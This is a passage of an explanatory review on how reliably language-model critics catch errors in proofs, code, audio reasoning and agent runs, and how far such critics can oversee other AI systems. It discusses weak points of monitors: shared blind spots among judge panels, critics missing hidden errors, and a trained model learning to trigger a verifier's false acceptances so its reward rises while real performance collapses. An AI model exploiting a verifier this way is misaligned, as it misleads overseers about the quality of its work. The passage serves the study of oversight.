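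The judges did much worse on natural errors. On 585 unaltered chains, the sentence-by-sentence judge detected wrong conclusions with an ordinary F1 of 0.67 using GPT-6 Sol and 0.74 using Gemini 4 Argon. DATUM scored 0.95 with either model, but left 13% to 15% of the chains undecided. The models ran without extended reasoning, and turning it on raised the sentence-by-sentence judge's F1 with GPT-6 Sol only from 0.67 to 0.71. These scores don't measure whether the judges found the right step.

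Some spatial questions have no single right answer, which is rarely a problem in mathematics. An example is the direction of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue from the central station, with north, south, east and west as the options. The statue's compass bearing from the station is 44.0°, just inside the northern quarter. But its longitude differs from the station's by 0.034° and its latitude by only 0.020°, so it lies mainly to the east on a map that plots raw coordinates. GPT-4o answered "north". Wang reports that the language-model judges disagreed about this answer and that none noticed the ambiguity. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark some of them wrong for a reasonable interpretation.

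### Software vulnerabilities

A model can be right that a program has a security flaw but wrong about where it is, just as a critic can reject a flawed proof but name the wrong step. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give the example of a C function that evicts an entry from a cache. The function first calls a helper that, according to an outdated comment, removes the entry, but the helper only removes the entry's key from an index. The function then frees the entry's memory if nothing else is using it, and passes the entry's name to a logging function. The bug is in this last line, which reads memory that the program may already have freed.

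One model correctly reported that a program used freed memory, but it relied on a misleading code comment and identified the wrong line, the one after a call to a helper function. Fixing only that line would leave the bug in place. A second model, acting as judge, also failed to detect that the location was wrong.

The researchers' system, VERA, makes the first model fill in a structured record of the pointers it is tracking, each point where the code allocates, frees or reads memory, and its verdict. Checks based mostly on fixed rules then compare the record with the code and look for contradictions within the record. In 86.8% of the cases where these checks flagged an error, a judge reading ordinary written explanations found nothing wrong.

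That figure isn't a normal miss rate, because no person had labelled the errors. The judge and VERA also examined different outputs: the judge read a free-form explanation, and VERA a structured record. VERA flagged records with right and wrong verdicts about equally often. For example, it flagged a conflict between the verdict and the rest of the record in 64% of records with a right verdict and 59% of those with a wrong one. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Another explanation is that many of the flags concern mistakes in filling in the record, which may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

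Their manual audit of 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions is more direct. The abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the closest figure in the published results covers only Claude Sonnet 5. That model cited outside knowledge, such as earlier bug reports, in 44% of its answers, and about 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited outside knowledge. Unverifiable claims about how the code behaves appeared in 19% to 34% of answers, depending on the model.

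A test with planted errors gives firmer evidence about the judges, because the researchers knew what they had changed. In records about freed memory, they altered the sequence of events, for example by dropping a step. GPT-4.1 caught 16% of these changes, DeepSeek-V3 caught 73% and Mistral Large caught all of them. DeepSeek-V3 also reported this kind of fault in 35% of records that had a different planted error. When the verdict contradicted the rest of the record, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large caught every case and DeepSeek-V3 caught 75%. GPT-4.1's difficulty with missing steps resembles the trouble critics have with gaps in proofs, but Mistral Large's result suggests that not every model shares it. The researchers attribute Mistral Large's high detection rates to excessive flagging, although its false-alarm rate for altered sequences was zero.

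### Reasoning about sound

*AudioProcessBench* tests 11 models on 3,872 chains about speech, music and other sounds, where a critic has to listen to the recording to check claims about it. It scores the models the same way PRMBench does, so the results aren't comparable with balanced F1 scores.

| Critic | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.3 | 40.8 |
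| Step-Audio-R1 | 53.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 54.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5 | 74.8 |

Finding errors on this benchmark depends at least as much on hearing as on reasoning. About three-quarters of the flawed steps misreport the recording, for instance by mentioning a sound that isn't there or mishearing a word. Fewer than 9% draw a bad inference from correct observations. A critic may therefore score low because it misheard the recording rather than because it failed to follow the argument.

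The labels could favor the top model, Gemini 3 Flash, because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafted them along with Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. People reviewed the chains on which the two drafting models disagreed, after discarding poor ones, but checked only a sample of 200 of those on which they agreed. If both models misheard a recording in the same way, the mistake probably stayed in the labels, and Gemini 3 Flash might get credit for repeating it.

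### Which patterns carry over from mathematics?

Models also tend to accept flawed steps when they check the work of agents. On *AgentProcessBench*, both Gemini 3 Flash and the best open model labelled steps as correct (+1) too often, the open model more so. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. Most mathematical benchmarks have no close equivalent to this difficulty with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful, for example, may depend on what the agent does with the results several steps later.

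Models also tend to have more trouble with their own errors. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. In *AudioProcessBench*, the two best open critics, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, had the largest drops. This may be partly because better models make subtler mistakes, which would be hard for any critic to find. Unlike the one in *Verification Mirage*, these two comparisons don't appear to adjust for this.

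Long reasoning helps less consistently than it does in mathematics. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy on agent runs by 6.1 points and its first-error accuracy by 5.3. But GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.2 Chat on both measures, mostly because of tasks with many turns. Fan, Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the chat model for extended dialogue and the thinking model for hard single questions.

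Training helps outside mathematics too, though it isn't clear how much of the gain would apply to new tasks. Fan, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Labelling every step +1 would have scored 63%, so the model may have gained several points just by learning how common each label is. Each task appears in five runs, so unless the researchers put all five in the same set, the model had trained on other attempts at the test tasks.

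Results with planted errors also depend on who wrote the surrounding text. *MedPRMBench* (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning and tested a PRM trained for the benchmark. The PRM caught 81.3% of the errors in chains written by experts but only 69.1% of those in chains written by language models.

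## How far can LLM critics be relied on to oversee other AI systems?

People can supervise an AI system by checking its work, but only while they can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to keep this possible when the work becomes too long or difficult for people to check unaided. One of the simplest is to have a language model criticize the work and let a person, or another program, act on the criticism. Researchers hope that judging work is easier than producing it, so that a critic no stronger than the system it checks could still catch that system's mistakes.

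### The argument and its first tests

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared this idea to computational complexity theory, where many problems have solutions that seem hard to find but are easy to check. They argued that the same applies to criticism, since finding a bug in a program is harder than confirming one that a critic has pointed out. A critic could therefore help people who would never have found the bug themselves.

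The comparison holds less well for written arguments. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but no such list of checks exists for a proof in ordinary language. The models that write the best proofs are also not always the best overall at judging them.

Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize short summaries of a passage, then had people list as many flaws as they could, with or without eight model-written critiques. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, with a flaw known to the writer. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

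The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. People wrote more criticisms with help, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, people missed more than half of the flaws the writers had planted.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the same approach on code written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mostly on code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each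 example. However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and about as thorough as the model's, with fewer invented bugs than the model's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

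CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. About three-quarters of the flagged cases did not lead to a much lower rating.

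The models in both studies are obsolete, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current critics. Neither study tested whether better feedback led to a better-trained model, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Help from a model can also mislead people. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

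### What the error rates mean in practice

On VerifierBench, the best critic, judged by verdict alone, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. Its usefulness depends on how many of the proofs it checks are invalid. If it checks 1,000 proofs and 100 are invalid, it accepts about 710 of the 900 valid proofs and 27 of the 100 invalid ones, so 27 of the 737 accepted proofs are flawed. It also rejects 190 valid proofs and 73 invalid ones, so 190 of its 263 rejections are mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of invalid proofs.

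| Invalid proofs (of 1,000) | Accepted | Flawed among the accepted | Rejected | Sound among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 784 | 3 (0.3%) | 216 | 209 (97%) |
| 100 | 737 | 27 (3.6%) | 263 | 190 (72%) |
| 500 | 528 | 134 (25%) | 472 | 106 (22%) |
| 900 | 319 | 240 (75%) | 681 | 21 (3%) |

As a filter, the critic does fairly well when 10% of the proofs are invalid. Only 3.6% of the proofs it accepts are flawed, although it also rejects about a fifth of the sound ones. That may be acceptable if a model can easily write more. But if half of the proofs are invalid, a quarter of those it accepts are still flawed. The risk compounds when an argument relies on several accepted results. With ten accepted lemmas whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 31% when 10% of the proofs are invalid and 95% when half are.

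As a training reward, the same critic would reinforce some bad proofs and withhold the reward from some good ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and automatically computed rewards. If the verifier's errors are random, they multiply the strength of the learning signal by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

For this critic, J = 1 − 0.267 − 0.211 = 0.522, so learning would be roughly half as fast but still in the right direction. If half of the proofs are invalid, a quarter of the rewarded proofs are flawed, while if only 10% are invalid, most of the unrewarded proofs are sound. Since this critic's false rejections are mostly for omitted detail, the model might learn to spell out routine steps instead of avoiding real errors.

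If the critic flagged proofs for a person to check, it would flag 263 in the 10% case, and 73 of those would be flawed. The person would have to read about 3.6 proofs for each flawed one found, compared with 10 when reading proofs at random, but would not see the 27 flawed proofs that the critic missed. If half of the proofs were flawed, 78% of the flags would be correct, but the critic would miss 134 flawed proofs.

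An alarm is most likely to be false when errors are rare, as people would hope they are in a system they already trust. If 10 of 1,000 proofs were invalid, about 29 of every 30 alarms would be false. A person who kept seeing false alarms might stop checking them carefully and miss a real error.

Kong and colleagues chose difficult proofs for VerifierBench, so these rates probably make the critics look worse than they would on easier proofs. But a rejection counts as correct even when the critic's reasons are wrong, so a person following up on a correct rejection might still look for the error in the wrong place.

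### When critics share blind spots

Several critics can check the same proof, but because language models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the proof is sound than agreement among independent critics would be. If three independent critics each accepted 26.7% of flawed proofs, all three would accept only about 2% of them, but they would also all accept only about half of the sound ones.

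Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel had nine judges (k = 9), and the average correlation between their errors was φ = 0.391, so it was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

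People often disagree about these sentence pairs too, and a judge was counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the human majority. The number of effective votes could therefore be different for proofs, where the right verdict depends less on opinion. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

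*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Olympiad proofs. It describes a system, built from Nvidia's Nemotron models, that accepted 25 proofs from one test run. An independent jury gave full marks to 23 of them. Three versions of the model had each judged the other two proofs eight times, and all 24 judgments of each proof gave it full marks, so requiring agreement among those judgments could not have caught the errors. The critics were otherwise quite accurate, since reinforcement learning had reduced their rate of false acceptances from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the different versions agreed on the mistakes that remained.

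Sun also found that prompted critics repeatedly accepted the same invalid research-level proofs, which suggests that their mistakes were not random. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for economic theory, makes the same point about agents that try to refute each other's claims. A critic's failure to refute a claim doesn't show that the claim is correct, and a false lemma that both the author model and the critic accept will go unnoticed.

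### Training against a critic

Training a model on a critic's verdicts can make the critic less reliable, even if the critic never changes. Suppose the model makes two kinds of error equally often, and the critic catches 90% of wrong calculations but only 20% of missing cases. At first, the critic catches 55% of flawed proofs, but eight in nine of the flawed proofs it accepts have a missing case.

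If training reinforces the accepted proofs until the model's errors match this new mixture, the critic will catch only 28% of flawed proofs, and only 21% after another round. The model may make fewer errors in total, but the critic will miss a larger share of them. This can happen even if the model has no information about the critic, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

Across the studies they review, Gupta and Joshi find that a verifier's random errors mostly slow learning, but false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. They can make the model's real performance stop improving or collapse while its reward keeps rising, sometimes even when such errors are rare at the start. A verifier's accuracy can also change as the trained model improves, so a score measured before training may be a poor guide to how reliable the verifier will be later.

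Most of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized models trained on mathematics, usually with verifiers that compare final answers or judge whole responses. The effect could be weaker or stronger for critics that examine every step of a proof. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) expect feedback to become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Developers can reduce the risk by having people check a sample of accepted work during training and by retraining the critic on the errors they find.

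The proof benchmarks contain honest mistakes or errors that researchers planted as tests. Scores on them are therefore weak evidence of how well a critic would catch an error that a system had tried to hide from it.

### A proof-search system that checked itself

Supervision can also fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics, as an October 2026 study shows. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system of agents to work on an open problem about communication. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the goal is to find the largest fraction of erasures that a code can withstand. The answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

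When an agent claimed to have a proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each checked it, and all three had to approve. The researchers ran the system three times, which took 186 hours in total and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none got all three approvals.

In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier had returned either an error or nothing the system could read. The system recorded these technical failures as rejections, which made the supervision look strict and successful. Because approval had to be unanimous, even a perfect proof would have failed in those cases, and the operators couldn't see this from the output. Treating a missing review as a rejection and requiring unanimity are both cautious rules, but together they produced a checker that usually couldn't accept anything.

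In three cases, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution that the GPT verifier rejected. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution to the problem three times. Gemini had written ten of the twelve attempts, so at least one of the three it approved was its own. The study does not show that catching these cases required a different model, because Gemini might also have rejected the solutions on a second reading. No expert ruled on the three disputed proofs.

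The critics also affected the system's memory. A program collected lemmas from the attempted proofs and the reviews for later agents to use. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. In one review, a critic corrected the arithmetic in a failed argument, pointing out that an equation gave 4/9 instead of 5/8. The program stored the correction as an established result, without recording that the equation came from an argument the critic was refuting.

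Later agents encountered 21 of these 24 lemmas, and about 12% of the answers they received from the library cited at least one. The researchers did not measure whether this led to worse proofs. The study also covered only twelve attempts at a single problem, so it can't show how common such failures are. The technical failures are easy to prevent. A system can record "no verdict" separately from "rejected", alert its operators when a critic fails, and label each stored statement with its source.

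### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

For some claims, people can use a check with a known chance of catching an error, however the AI system arrived at its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyze reviews built from such checks. For example, a person can check a claimed product of two large matrices, which are grids of numbers, without redoing the whole multiplication. The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. An incorrect product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time.

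Adding checks doesn't always help, because people make mistakes too, and each extra check is another chance to reject a correct product. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate when a series of small checks can keep the rates of both accepting wrong products and rejecting correct ones below a chosen limit. Their guarantees require a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check. A critic's average benchmark score doesn't provide that limit, and most proofs in ordinary language have no random test that would.

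Formal proof checking can be relied on further than LLM critics. Lean now certifies major proofs that AI systems have found, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

Small details can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction on whole numbers from 0 upward stops at zero, so n − m + m = n fails for n = 0 and m = 1, because 0 − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. If it assumes that a number is both below 3 and above 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

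*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to guard against such problems. One model solves a problem, a second translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the statement matches the original. After that check, a fourth writes a proof for Lean to verify. If the proof fails, a judge decides whether to repair the code or rework the mathematics. In one competition problem, the first solution gave π⁷ where the correct answer contained π⁶, and the failed proof sent the system back to correct it.

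The system correctly answered all 93 problems in three recent competition sets and solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Leang and colleagues nevertheless call its output a "soft certificate", because Lean guarantees the proof but a language model judges the statement. Their tests without this judge showed that it was essential for preventing false certificates. The system therefore still depends on a prompted critic, although comparing two short statements is a much smaller task than checking a long proof.

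Statements in advanced mathematics are harder to translate. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent using GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% of all 227 were faithful to the original. At least a third of the translations that Lean could process therefore changed the meaning of the original statement.

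ProofPatch helps people review such statements. For example, a reviewer can remove an assumption, and the tool will test whether the theorem still holds or search for a counterexample. On 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those it flagged as unfaithful were unfaithful, depending on the kind of evidence. A statement it doesn't flag could still be wrong, so the reviewer makes the final judgment.

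ProofPatch also tracks whether earlier reviews still apply. In one example, an agent rewrites the definition of a function that keeps a number within a given range. Every proof in the file still passes, and the theorems about the function look the same, but the function now gives a different value when the lower limit is above the upper one. ProofPatch blocks the change and sends the affected theorems back for review. Reviewers can protect a statement this way, and in 344 tests with an AI agent, no change to a protected statement got through.

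*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes numerical tests of Lean statements that found many defects a language-model judge had missed, including some in statements that existing datasets had labelled correct. But in one collection, four of the tests' twelve flags were false alarms, all caused by mistakes in connecting the test to the code.

Software has the same problem, because a program can satisfy a formal specification that leaves out something important. *VerusEval* (2026) studies specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. Of the accepted specifications that the researchers could compare with a reference, they proved only 46.8% equivalent to it. The true share may be higher, since a failure to prove equivalence doesn't show that two specifications differ.

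Formal checking reduces what people have to trust. They can ignore the proof, but they still have to judge the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter. This works only for claims that someone can express formally, so it helps less in deciding whether an agent's web search was useful or its email was appropriate.

### What imperfect critics can still do

There are good reasons to expect critics to improve. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. But they also found that models could sometimes tell that an answer was poor without being able to explain why, and this gap between recognizing and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models.

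Some recent panels of critics have done well. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 judged each proof three times and accepted it if at least two verdicts were favorable. One of the benchmark's creators inspected ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but with so small a sample, up to about a quarter of accepted proofs could still be flawed. The paper also cites another benchmark on which a model agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, though that model had a reference proof for comparison.

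Computation helps most when researchers use it to search for specific errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate finding a possible error from confirming it. Their method, OSVerify, has a model look for errors in the whole solution and then in successively smaller parts. The model then judges, usually 16 times for each suspected error, whether that error is real and serious. OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of these judgments confirm any one error.

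On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b was better at judging whether a named error was serious than at judging whether a whole solution was valid. It scored 0.90 at separating serious errors from false or minor ones and 0.68 at separating valid solutions from invalid ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This supports the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one, even for the same model.

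The next table shows how many invalid solutions the model rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. "Voting" means 16 separate judgments of the whole solution.

| Collection | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level proofs | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

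More computation eventually stopped improving the results, whether it was used for extra votes on whole solutions or for dividing solutions into smaller parts. The researchers chose the best rejection threshold for each method using the same solutions they tested it on, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. Even with training, the critic passed more than a third of the invalid research-level proofs.

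Such a critic can still save experts a lot of work when valid solutions are rare. Nie and colleagues calculate how many accepted solutions a person has to review for each valid one found:

reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − f) / (ps)

Here p is the share of solutions that are sound, and s and f are the critic's accuracy on sound and flawed solutions. Suppose 1 solution in 100 is sound, and the critic has the VerifierBench rates used above. A person who reviewed only the solutions the critic accepted would read about 35 for each sound one found, instead of 100. The critic would also discard about a fifth of the sound solutions, which is why Nie and colleagues limit false rejections first and then try to reject as many flawed solutions as possible.

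They also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed, though the main results held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in an earlier version of another paper, which proves a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 50 years. People and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake. These cases show that critics can already find real errors in research mathematics, but how much expert time they save also depends on how many of the errors they report are not real.
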